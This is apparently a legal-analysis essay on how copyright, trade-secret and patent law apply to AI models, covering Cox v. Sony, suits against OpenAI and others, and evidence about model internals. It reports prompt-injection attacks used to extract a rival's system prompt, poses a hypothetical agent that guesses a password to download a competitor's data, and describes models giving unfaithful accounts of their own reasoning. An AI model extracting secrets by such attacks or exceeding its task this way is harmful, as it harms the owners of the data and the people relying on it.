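Cox sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music owners sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to infringe. Cox sent warnings and suspended service, and a subscriber who drew more than 13 notices risked termination. By its own account, these steps ended 98% of the infringement identified. But Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. A jury awarded the music owners $1 billion. The appeals court threw out the award but upheld contributory liability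 because Cox had kept serving connections that it knew people would use to infringe.

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, left owners only two ways to prove that a provider intended its service to be used for infringement:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts. The file-sharing companies in *Grokster* did this by promoting their software as a tool for infringing.
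- **A service tailored to infringement.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony's Betamax video recorder failed this test in 1984 because people could lawfully record a programme to watch later.

Cox had done neither. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough for liability, nor is failing to stop them. The Court took a similar view of patent inducement ten weeks later in *Hikma*.

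Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed only with the result. She wrote that earlier cases had left room for other common-law theories, such as aiding and abetting, and that the majority had ruled these out without a meaningful explanation. She pointed out that, under the majority's rule, a provider could sell a connection to a customer who says his last provider cut him off for piracy, without becoming liable. She also thought the decision made the statutory safe harbour obsolete, since providers no longer need its protection. But she would not have held Cox liable, because a notice identified only a connection, and the infringer might be anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

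Sotomayor's reasoning would help an AI developer less than it helped Cox. A developer that hosts a chatbot can often link an account to a prompt and an output, so after a specific complaint it may know who infringed and what they copied. Under the majority's rule, that knowledge does not make it liable.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that the Court's decision will make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement. A general-purpose chatbot has many lawful uses, so it is not tailored to infringement. A developer would be more exposed if it advertised its chatbot as a way to read paywalled articles for free, or sold a model that only reproduced one novelist's books.

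Owners therefore have a strong reason to argue that the developer itself made the copy, because direct infringement requires no intent. Developers have an equally strong reason to argue that the user made it, because if volition makes the user the only direct infringer, *Cox* protects the developer from most claims that it helped. Perplexity combined the volition and *Cox* arguments in April 2026, according to MLex's *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims* (2026).

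*Cox* also undermines Goodyear's proposal, which predates the decision. The notice-and-revision test would hold a developer liable for knowing of an infringement and failing to prevent more, but the Court said that is not enough for contributory liability. If the model were the direct infringer and its developer had neither induced the infringement nor tailored the model to it, the poet would usually have nobody to sue. Congress could enact the test, but courts can no longer adopt it as a form of contributory liability.

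Vicarious liability remains possible because *Cox* did not decide it. A party is vicariously liable if it profits directly from another's infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it does not know of the infringement. A developer that can filter outputs and close accounts has considerable control. Direct profit is harder to prove, because the appeals court in *Cox* held that a flat monthly fee did not count when customers paid the same whatever they did online. Many chatbot subscriptions also charge a flat fee. A developer that charges by the word earns money from an infringing answer, but no more than from a lawful one of the same length.

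### The output claims against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over both training and outputs. In April 2025 Judge Stein allowed contributory infringement claims over users' conduct to proceed. He found it plausible that users had infringed, given the publishers' many examples of infringing outputs and widely publicized accounts of infringement by users. In December 2025 he let similar claims by the publisher Ziff Davis proceed, along with claims that the outputs themselves infringed. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025) points out that he relied on a standard under which it was enough that a defendant knew or had reason to know of infringement, and warned that the Supreme Court might reject it.

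*Cox* did reject it. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the Times had given up its contributory claim against OpenAI. The Times tried to bring a new one against Microsoft, alleging that Microsoft had built a computing platform specifically to train OpenAI's models. The Times was trying to fit the second route in *Cox*, with OpenAI instead of ChatGPT's users as the direct infringer.

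In August Stein refused to let the Times and the Daily News newspapers add this theory because they had not justified raising it so late. He did not decide whether it was sound. His orders, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), also dismissed the news publishers' existing contributory claims over users' conduct. The dismissal is final, except that Ziff Davis may be able to refile its claims about certain later models, including GPT-5.

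The direct claims remain. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, argues that ChatGPT hardly ever reproduces the publishers' articles:

| Test | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched real conversations | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim passages |
| OpenAI's expert asked about 710 random articles | Over 68,000 outputs | No verbatim passages |
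| OpenAI's expert tried to defeat safeguards for 19 articles | Over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Experts for several publishers tried to force reproduction | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of under 2.6% of the works; under 4.4% of each of those on average |

These are one side's figures, though OpenAI says the publishers' searches of real conversations found similarly low rates. A low rate can still produce many copies. OpenAI says over a billion people use its models each week, and if each had one conversation a week, 24 passages per 20 million conversations would come to about 1,200 passages a week.

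The rate may also have been higher before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before the filter.

The rarity of infringing outputs helps OpenAI argue that training is fair use, but it does not excuse an output that infringes. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its brief that a claim over any particular output would require "a separate analysis". The publishers' motion covers only training, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). A ruling on training might therefore leave claims over particular outputs undecided. Stein had not ruled by early November 2026.

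He also has to consider answers based on web pages that ChatGPT fetches when a user asks a question. OpenAI argues that this feature extracts facts and limits the words it takes from any one source, and that publishers implicitly permitted it until they blocked it. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, considers the training probably fair but the reproduction of fetched pages probably not. Fetching weakens the volition defence, because OpenAI's system chooses and retrieves the page.

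### Other suits over outputs

In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, publishers accuse an AI developer of reproducing news articles and providing summaries that replace them. Some of the outputs copied entire paragraphs. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) reports that a New York judge refused in November 2025 to dismiss the claims over summaries or the claims of secondary liability. The ruling on secondary liability came before *Cox*, so it is a weak guide to whether such claims would survive now.

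Inducement claims have a better chance. In 2024 a California judge let visual artists pursue direct and induced infringement claims against the image-model companies Stability AI and Runway. According to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024), the evidence against Runway included images that mimicked the artists' work when users typed in the artists' names. Disney and other studios argue that *Cox* leaves room for a similar claim against the image generator Midjourney, because they accuse it of intentionally promoting infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*).

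Owners can also sue the user. Alcon, a producer of *Blade Runner 2049*, refused to let Tesla use the film's imagery at a promotional event. It alleges that Tesla and Elon Musk then used an AI image generator to make a similar picture. Mondaq's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* reports that the judge found the copying claim plausible and refused to dismiss it. If Alcon proves its account, neither volition nor *Cox* will help Tesla much, because Tesla obtained the picture and showed it to an audience.

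## When a model works out or reveals a trade secret

A chatbot that explains in its own words how a company makes its glue may disclose a trade secret, even though it does not infringe copyright, which does not protect facts or methods. Suppose the secret recipe is to add 2.4% of a certain catalyst and cure the glue at 140°C for nine minutes, and a model gives a rival those numbers. Whether anyone is liable depends on how the model got the numbers and what the people involved knew.

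### The federal act and the EU directive

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court. Its definitions, in section 1839 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021), treat acquiring a secret separately from using or disclosing it. Acquiring one is misappropriation if the person knows or has reason to know that somebody obtained it by improper means. Using or disclosing one without consent is misappropriation in three situations:

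- The person used improper means to learn the secret.
- At the time of the use or disclosure, the person knows or has reason to know that the secret came through someone who used improper means, or under a duty to keep it secret or limit its use.
- The person learns that the information is a secret and reached them by accident or mistake, and learns this before materially changing their position.

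Improper means include misrepresentation and electronic espionage, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation.

Like the American act, the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) permits independent discovery and the study of products on public sale, and it makes anyone who receives a secret second-hand liable if they knew or should have known of the wrongdoing. It fits AI more closely than the American act in two respects. It expressly forbids unauthorized copying of files from which a secret can be deduced, so a firm that copies a rival's restricted oven logs and has a model deduce the recipe cannot defend itself by arguing that it never took the recipe itself. It also covers dealing in goods that significantly benefit from a misappropriated secret, though it is unclear whether a model counts as goods.

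| How the model came to give the recipe | Who is liable at first | What changes once the owner gives notice |
|---|---|---|
| It inferred the recipe from public data | Nobody | Nothing |
| The recipe was in scraped training data | Whoever leaked it; the developer only if it had reason to know | The developer, if it keeps disclosing a recipe that is still secret |
| A user had typed it in as confidential | The developer, if it broke a promise of confidentiality | Other users who received it and keep using it |
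| A person directed the model to reconstruct it | That person, if the means were improper | Others who use the result |

### Inference from public data

The glue maker has published a safety sheet and a patent on an earlier product, and it once advertised for an engineer with experience of ovens at 140°C. A chemist has measured the glue's composition for a journal. If a model works out the recipe by combining these sources, that is independent derivation, and neither the developer nor the user is liable. ABA's *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of a handbook for practitioners, quotes the Restatement, an influential summary of American common law, as accepting "analysis of publicly available products or information". A letter from the glue maker would not change this, because it is not wrongful to work out something you know a rival regards as secret.

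A model's ability to infer a trade secret can also end its protection, because the law does not protect information that rivals can readily ascertain by proper means. In a post on the blog Written Description (2025), the trade secret scholar Camilla Hrdy says someone who uses ChatGPT to find another company's secrets could be liable. But she would first ask whether AI has made the information so easy to find that it is no longer a secret.

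Whether the recipe is readily ascertainable depends on how much time and money it takes to turn the model's answer into a reliable recipe. Suppose a model lists 40 plausible recipes, one of them right, and each takes a week and $5,000 to test. A rival would need about 20 tests on average, or some $100,000 and nearly five months. That is lawful reverse engineering, but it is hardly a ready way to find the recipe. If several public models give the right recipe first every time, and a single test confirms it, the glue maker probably has no secret left to enforce, even against an employee who takes the recipe tomorrow. An employee who took it in 2022, when no model could have worked it out, would still be liable for what he did then.

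The owner can fairly object if the models can give the recipe only because it leaked into their training data. A developer whose own model spread a secret should not be able to rely on that model's answers to show that the secret was easy to find. The test is also weak if the defendant's expert, who already knows the answer, asks the models whether 2.4% sounds right.

Owners may respond by withholding some of the information they now publish. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, foresee an arms race in which companies must keep improving their protections as more information becomes ascertainable, and may overinvest in them. For the glue maker, reasonable measures might come to include leaving oven temperatures out of job advertisements.

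### Secrets in scraped training data

Suppose a former employee posted the recipe on a forum, and a developer's crawler collected the page with millions of others. If thousands of people read the post, the recipe is no longer secret, and the glue maker can pursue only the former employee. If the post was obscure and soon came down, a court may find that the recipe remained secret.

The developer is probably not liable at this stage, because none of its staff knew what the page held. But "reason to know" is easier to prove than the knowledge or willful blindness that patent inducement requires. A developer that trains on a site known for publishing stolen company files has reason to know it is acquiring stolen secrets, even if it cannot identify any of them.

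The developer's own method of collection may also be improper, as *Compulife v. Newman* shows. Compulife sells software for comparing life insurance quotes, and anyone could look up individual quotes online for free. Its competitors used a bot to collect them in bulk. The trial court found that they took between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes (FisherBroyles, 2024).

The first trial judge found no misappropriation, because each quote was public and the defendants owed Compulife no duty. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, vacated that ruling in 2020. According to Proskauer, the court reasoned that looking up quotes by hand would generally be proper, but using automation to scrape large portions of the database could be improper. Winston & Strawn's *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Scraping Publicly Available Data May Constitute Trade Secret* explains that no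 earlier duty was needed, because using a secret obtained by improper means is wrongful in itself. After a second trial, the trial court awarded compensatory and punitive damages and held the defendants jointly liable, according to Stanford's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman*. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the finding of misappropriation in 2024.

The appeals court compared the bot to the aeroplane in *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), from which two photographers took pictures of a half-built chemical plant. Flying over the plant was legal, but the court in that case held that DuPont did not have to put a roof over the building site to keep its process secret.

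An owner might try to extend this reasoning to inference, but the argument should fail in most cases. It would be that if a bot is improper because it collects more than any person could, a model may be improper when it draws conclusions no person could. Compulife's competitors took the database piece by piece from Compulife's own service, whereas a model that reasons from a safety sheet and a job advertisement takes nothing the glue maker was guarding. The federal act also protects independent derivation without limiting it to what people can do unaided. *Compulife* is a much more serious warning to a developer whose crawler sends a public pricing tool millions of queries to build a training set.

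### What a notice letter changes

Liability under the act depends on what a person knew at the time of each use or disclosure, so conduct that began innocently can become misappropriation. In June the glue maker writes to the developer that a former employee leaked the recipe, and shows that the model gives it to anyone who asks. If the recipe is still secret, each later answer containing it is a disclosure by a company that knows where it came from. The developer cannot rely on *Hikma*'s rule about omissions, as a supplier accused of patent inducement could, because it is making the disclosures itself, through its own servers. It would have to filter the recipe out or retrain the model.

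Answering unrelated questions is a much weaker basis for liability, even if the weights still contain the recipe. A developer that published the weights before the letter cannot recall them, but continuing to offer the download may be a further disclosure.

An owner who gives notice has to describe the secret, because the developer can't act on a letter that says only "your model contains our secrets." That description discloses the secret to another company, so the glue maker should get a confidentiality agreement before sending its recipe.

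A user's position can depend on how the leak happened. Suppose a rival manufacturer got the recipe from the model in January, spent $2 million on new ovens in March and received a letter about the leak in June. If the glue maker's web team had published the recipe by mistake, the rival may keep using it, because it changed its position by buying the ovens before it knew. If a disloyal employee leaked the recipe, the exception for mistakes does not apply, and using it after June is misappropriation even though the rival has already bought the ovens. In the second case, a court applying the EU directive may let an innocent rival pay compensation instead of stopping, if stopping would cause disproportionate harm.

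### Confidential input that surfaces for others

An employee of the glue maker pastes the recipe into a chatbot and asks how to shorten the curing time. The developer trains its next model on users' conversations, and a year later a competitor gets the recipe from that model. If the developer had promised to keep the conversation confidential, it has breached a duty and is the obvious defendant. If its terms allowed training on conversations, it will argue that the user consented. The glue maker will answer that the employee had no authority to consent, but the developer may have had no reason to know that.

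The owner may first struggle to show that a secret still exists. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, alleged that OpenAI had watched her use ChatGPT and commercialized the "protocols and frameworks" she developed there, including a way of giving the model lasting memory. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* rejected the claim on 5 January 2026. Judge Jon Tigar held that she had alleged no measures to keep the frameworks secret and had disclosed them to OpenAI by using ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the output, but owning information does not make it secret. The result did not depend on whether the terms were enforceable against her.

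IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) treats the case as a warning about sharing confidential information with an AI platform. The warning is sensible, but *Trinidad* is weak authority for a rule that typing a secret into any chatbot ends its legal protection. The judge called the plaintiff's theory "highly improbable" and noted that other courts had dismissed her similar suits as frivolous. He also relied on a Supreme Court statement about disclosure to people who have no duty to keep the information confidential. A business whose contract forbids the developer to train on its prompts or share them has imposed that duty, much as it does when it stores files with a cloud storage company.

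### The disputed enzyme discovery

When a person's unpublished work matches a model's output, it can be very hard to tell whether one came from the other. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), a CNN report, describes such a dispute. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents searching DNA databases had found an unusual pattern in viruses that infect bacteria, in which an enzyme sits beside a long row of repeated DNA, somewhat like the repeats in the gene-editing system CRISPR.

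Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team already knew of the pattern. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing, and told the Times he was concerned that the information "was used to train future versions of the models", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026).

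Mestre has not alleged deliberate copying. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" but said he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that people had guided the search more than Anthropic's account implied.

Anthropic said that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that Claude was not trained on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those transcripts. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's technical report (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), describes session transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognized the repeats.

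The transcripts are good evidence that Claude noticed the repeats in the data it was searching. They are weaker evidence of why it found them worth pursuing, because they record the search and not the training. Mestre's evidence is a close match and work stored in a Claude account, but the match may be a coincidence. The enzyme was already known, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems", according to Bot Mutiny.

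If Anthropic's statement about training is right, Mestre's chats did not teach Claude the pattern, and a trade secret claim based on training would fail. If the statement is wrong, Mestre would still have to show that the findings were a trade secret, that his account's terms kept them confidential, and that Anthropic knew or had reason to know it was using them without permission. Anthropic's report has since made the pattern public, so it can no longer be a trade secret.

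### Directing a model at a rival's secret

A company that wants a competitor's glue recipe can buy the glue, analyse it in a laboratory and have a model work out how to make it, because reverse engineering is lawful even when the aim is to compete. It cannot give the model a stolen manual or have the model pose as a customer to get past a restriction. If it does, the person who directs the work is liable. The developer of a general-purpose model normally is not, because the developer has no reason to know what the user is doing.

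Liability is harder to decide when an agent chooses the improper means itself. Suppose a manager asks an agent to find out how the rival cures its glue, and the agent guesses a password and downloads the oven settings. The manager could argue that nobody at the company used improper means. The rival would reply that the agent was the company's tool, as the bot was in *Compulife*, and that anyone who read the agent's log before using the settings had reason to know they were improperly obtained. The company would find the second argument very hard to rebut. If nobody read the log, the result is less certain, but a court would probably have little sympathy for a company that asked an agent to find out a competitor's process and never checked how it did so.

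According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical, accusing it of dozens of "prompt injection" attacks on its model. These attacks use inputs written to make a model reveal information it should withhold. Pathway allegedly impersonated a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get access. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) identifies the alleged secret as the system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenEvidence gave its model.

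A defendant could argue that asking a chatbot questions is reverse engineering, and that an owner whose product reveals its instructions on request has not protected them. This argument is reasonable for someone who used an open service under their own name, but much weaker for someone who posed as a medical provider, because the act lists misrepresentation as an improper means.

No court decided the point in Pathway's case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 after another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway, but kept its claims and planned to pursue them in a separate suit against Doximity. OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, soon afterwards. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025) records that Doximity asked a Massachusetts judge in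 September 2025 to dismiss the suit against it, calling the suit an attempt to stifle competition. The Doximity suit still appears to be pending.

Deliberate distillation, in which a company trains a model on a rival model's outputs, also differs from unplanned learning because people choose the target and often agree to terms that forbid distillation. But a company needs more than suspicion of a rival to support a claim. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI because asking a new hire about past work is not encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

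### Do jurors judge AI more harshly?

"Improper means" is a flexible standard, so jurors' attitudes to AI can affect the result. In *The AI Penalty in Trade Secret Law*, Hrdy and the law scholars Joseph Avery and Mike Schuster tested this by surveying mock jurors about a dispute modelled on *Compulife*, in which a company used a bot to scrape a competitor's data. The conduct was the same in every version, but only some versions described it as AI. According to Rutgers, where Hrdy teaches, the results suggest that jurors may be more likely to find liability, and to award higher damages, when a defendant uses AI instead of people.

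Avery found a similar effect in copyright. The University of Miami's *AI artwork faces higher legal scrutiny, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants compared an original work with two identical imitations, one attributed to a person and the other to AI. They judged the imitation attributed to AI significantly more infringing.

Practitioners have raised doubts about the trade secret study. Nikhil Pradhan, quoted in Foley & Lardner's *Nikhil Pradhan Explores Jury Perceptions of AI in Trade Secret Disputes*, questions whether the AI label can be "teased apart so neatly" from the conduct, and suggests the study may have measured a wider anxiety about automation. Jessica Kaempf says in Fenwick's *Can Jurors’ ‘Anti-AI Bias’ Affect Trade Secret Litigation?* that any bias will depend on the jury, including how much its members know about technology.

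Pradhan's doubt matters more to researchers than to defendants, who lose the same money whether jurors dislike AI or automation in general. Kaempf's doubt is more useful in practice, because a survey average cannot predict what twelve jurors will decide after hearing both sides and the judge's instructions. The scenario also involved a bot that took data from a competitor. Jurors might be more forgiving of a company whose model worked out a recipe from a safety sheet and a job advertisement, but the study did not test that.

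## Proving what a model does and where it learned it

A haulage company suspects that a rival's route planner uses its patented method, but it can see only the routes. It has to prove what the planner does but not where the planner learned the method, because independent invention is no defence to patent infringement. If a chatbot gives out a glue maker's secret recipe, the glue maker has to prove both, and it cannot tell whether the model worked the recipe out or learned it from a leaked manual. A novelist suing over copied text also has to prove both. In all three cases the other side usually holds most of the evidence.

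### Same answers, different steps

Two models can give identical answers by different methods, so matching outputs do not prove matching steps. The best-studied example is modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to do this with the numbers 0 to 112 and worked out its method from the weights:

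1. The network turns each number into a point on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of an angle.
2. It multiplies these coordinates to get the point for the sum, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

Here w, the frequency, sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The network used five frequencies and added up the scores. To test their explanation, the researchers removed those five frequencies, which reduced the network's performance to chance. Removing the other 95% slightly improved performance.

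Later that year Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that a similar network did the same task differently. They called the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock method adds the angles to get 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza method instead takes the point midway between the two numbers. That point lies on a line through the centre at 15°, as do the midpoints for 11 and 2 and for 9 and 4. The network can identify the answer from the line, without multiplying the coordinates. Its score for each answer is

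|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor weakens the scores when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, but the correct answer still scores highest. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. They could tell the methods apart because they had the weights and all the scores, whereas a customer of a hosted model normally sees only the answers.

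### Mapping a claim onto each method

Suppose a patent claims a method of modular addition with the three steps below. A court would probably reject the claim as abstract mathematics, but it is short enough to compare with both networks.

| Claimed step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Representing each number as a point on a circle | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Multiplying the points' coordinates to obtain the point for the sum | Yes | No: it averages the points and uses absolute values |
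| (c) Selecting the answer that best matches that point | Yes | Yes, or nearly |

Only the Clock network infringes literally. The Pizza network could still infringe under the doctrine of equivalents if its substitute for step (b) performs substantially the same function, in substantially the same way, with substantially the same result. The function is the same. The result is close, since the calculation produces a point in the right direction, though sometimes too near the centre. But averaging is a different way to calculate the point, so the patent owner would probably lose. The owner would have an even weaker case if it had added the word "multiplying" to get the patent granted, because owners usually cannot reclaim what they gave up in the application.

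A claim to "combining" the coordinates would cover both networks, but it would also be easier to invalidate with earlier work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one abstract algorithm. That description would help the owner of a broad claim but not the owner of a narrow one, because two methods can follow the same general plan and still differ in the step that the patent claims.

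### When experts disagree about the weights

Researchers who can inspect a model's weights may still disagree about how it works. For *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded two of the networks that Zhong's group had trained, one of each supposed type. They studied neurons in groups instead of one at a time and found the same disc-shaped pattern in both networks. They concluded that the two networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

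If the researchers are right, the network that looked like a literal infringer may never perform step (b). The patent owner could still argue that the multiplication happens in a later layer, where the researchers accept that more complex combinations can occur. So each side could call a competent expert who had examined the same file. These networks are tiny, and a dispute over a large language model would be harder to resolve. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized language models add with the Clock algorithm, so the same argument could arise over those models.

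An expert who finds no sign of a patented method in a model may have used the wrong analytical tool. For example, researchers had struggled to explain how networks learn modular multiplication because the usual mathematical transform made the weights look disorderly. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transform suited to multiplication reveals that the networks use a simple method, converting the problem into addition.

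A defendant that has deleted the disputed weights cannot safely train a replacement and test that instead. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network ends up using, so a second training run may produce a network that differs in the feature a claim describes.

### Asking the model how it did it

A lawyer who asks a model how it produced a result may get a wrong answer. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59, they found that one path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

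A model's written reasoning has similar problems. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers put the answer in the prompt, and models often invented a derivation without mentioning that they had been given the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's explanations can vary between runs on the same input. Either an owner or a defendant could therefore repeat a question until the model gave an answer that helped their case.

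*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that these explanations helped other models predict what the explaining model would do, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But predicting a model's answer is different from identifying the steps that produced it, as the Clock and the Pizza show. Investigators can reasonably start with a model's explanation, but it is poor evidence for their conclusions.

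Proving what a model does is much easier if the model writes a program or calls other software. An engineer can read a compression program line by line, even if a model wrote it, and a log of an agent's commands may show each step. Even without the program, an engineer may be able to tell from a compressed file that it stores differences between sensor readings instead of the readings themselves. The patent owner does not need to show that every run uses the patented method, because a system that performs it only some of the time still infringes, as Rao and Gholz note.

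### Section 295 and the burden of proof

A patent owner normally has to prove infringement on the balance of probabilities. Section 295 of the Patent Act can reverse that burden in a suit over a product allegedly made by a patented process. The court must find that:

- there is a substantial likelihood that the defendant used the process to make the product; and
- the owner made a reasonable effort to find out which process the defendant used, but could not.

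The court then presumes that the defendant used the patented process, and the defendant must prove otherwise. Rao and Gholz trace the rule to concern about foreign manufacturers beyond the reach of American discovery, the procedure by which parties obtain evidence from each other. Courts have also applied the rule to domestic companies. As an example of an owner's evidence, a House committee cited trace impurities that reveal how a manufacturer made a chemical. An owner might also show that no other process was commercially practical.

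Rao and Gholz recommend section 295 for suits over AI, but they do not examine the word "product", which excludes most of what software produces. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), the Federal Circuit limited the companion rule on imports to manufactured physical goods, so that rule does not cover a recommended route. Section 295 probably does not either, because Congress enacted both rules in 1988 in similar language. A digital file might still qualify, since a California trial court treated an electronic catalogue as a product under the import rule in 2007. But section 295 does not apply to a suit that only accuses a company of running a method, because no product is at issue.

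The section fits a factory much better. Suppose a model controls a rubber press, and the cured rubber shows signs of a patented heating schedule. If the patent owner cannot establish which schedule the factory used, the factory may have to prove that it used another. A log of temperatures and times could quickly show which one it used, but a factory without a log might lose because nobody can explain the model's decisions.

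Where section 295 doesn't apply, the owner depends on discovery. Some federal courts' patent rules require an accused company to hand over source code or other documents that show how its product works. Source code alone may show little about how a trained model works, so the owner should also ask for the weights and logs. The British patent firm Marks & Clerk warns that claimants may have to spend heavily on disclosure before they can judge their chances, and that British courts have been reluctant to order much of it.

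### Training records and output logs

Training records are the best evidence of where a model learned something. They can include the collected files, the dates they were collected, and the filters that removed some of the files. If an author's novel is in the training files, the developer can hardly deny having had access to it. If the records are complete and the novel is missing, the author must show that the model was exposed to the text another way.

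The developer normally holds the training records and controls how the other side inspects them. In the New York litigation, OpenAI let the publishers search its training data on computers it had set up. The publishers told the court in November 2024 that OpenAI's engineers had erased about a week of their search work from one machine. They did not allege that this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change the publishers had requested. The EU requires developers to publish summaries of their training content, but these describe large sources and do not list every work.

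Output logs show what a model told its users, but not what the developer trained it on. In 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations, but in January 2026 Judge Stein upheld the order to hand over all 20 million. The logs then also became useful to OpenAI as evidence that ChatGPT rarely repeats the publishers' articles.

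### Membership inference and its error rates

An owner without access to the records can try membership inference, which uses the model's response to a text to estimate whether that text was in the training data. The simplest version checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the text's exact wording. Unlike extraction, which can be strong evidence of memorization, membership inference does not require the model to reproduce the text.

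Two error rates determine how much a positive result is worth. Let t be the share of training texts that the test correctly flags, f the share of other texts that it wrongly flags, and π the probability, before testing, that the developer used the text. The probability that a flagged text was in the training data is then

tπ ÷ (tπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a test flags 30% of the texts that were in the training data and 1% of those that were not. If other evidence suggests a 50% chance that the developer trained on a particular novel, a positive result raises that to 97%. If the owner tests thousands of documents, of which perhaps 1% were in the training data, a flagged document has only a 23% chance of having been used. A negative result is weak evidence in either case, because the test misses 70% of the training texts.

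Michael Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that most methods for detecting whether a document was in a model's training data barely beat guessing on language models whose training data they could check. Developers train on so much text that one ordinary document leaves little trace, and many documents outside the training data resemble those in it. Earlier results had looked better partly because researchers compared old training texts with newly published ones, so a test could succeed by detecting when a text was written. An expert who cannot measure a test's false positive rate on comparable texts should not tell a jury that the model "must have" seen a document.

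Owners can prepare stronger evidence in advance. A publisher could choose one string at random from a million candidates, hide it on its website and keep the rest private. If a later model had not trained on the hidden string, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of giving that string a higher probability than all the others. Such a result would show that the developer collected the page or a copy of it, but not that the model learned any particular method from it.

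### Clean training sets

A developer can try to prove independence by training a model on data that excludes the disputed work. Software companies use a similar method called a clean room, in which engineers write a program without seeing a competitor's code. In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), a judge concluded that the similarities between two companies' programs came from what the programs had to do, based partly on clean-room code.

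If a developer excluded the right holder's text before training the accused model, and the exclusion worked, the model cannot have learned the result from that text in training. Removing the original document is not enough if the training data still includes a forum post that repeats its contents or examples that another model wrote from the document. The developer needs dated records of what it collected and removed, and it must also rule out prompts and search tools as sources of the result.

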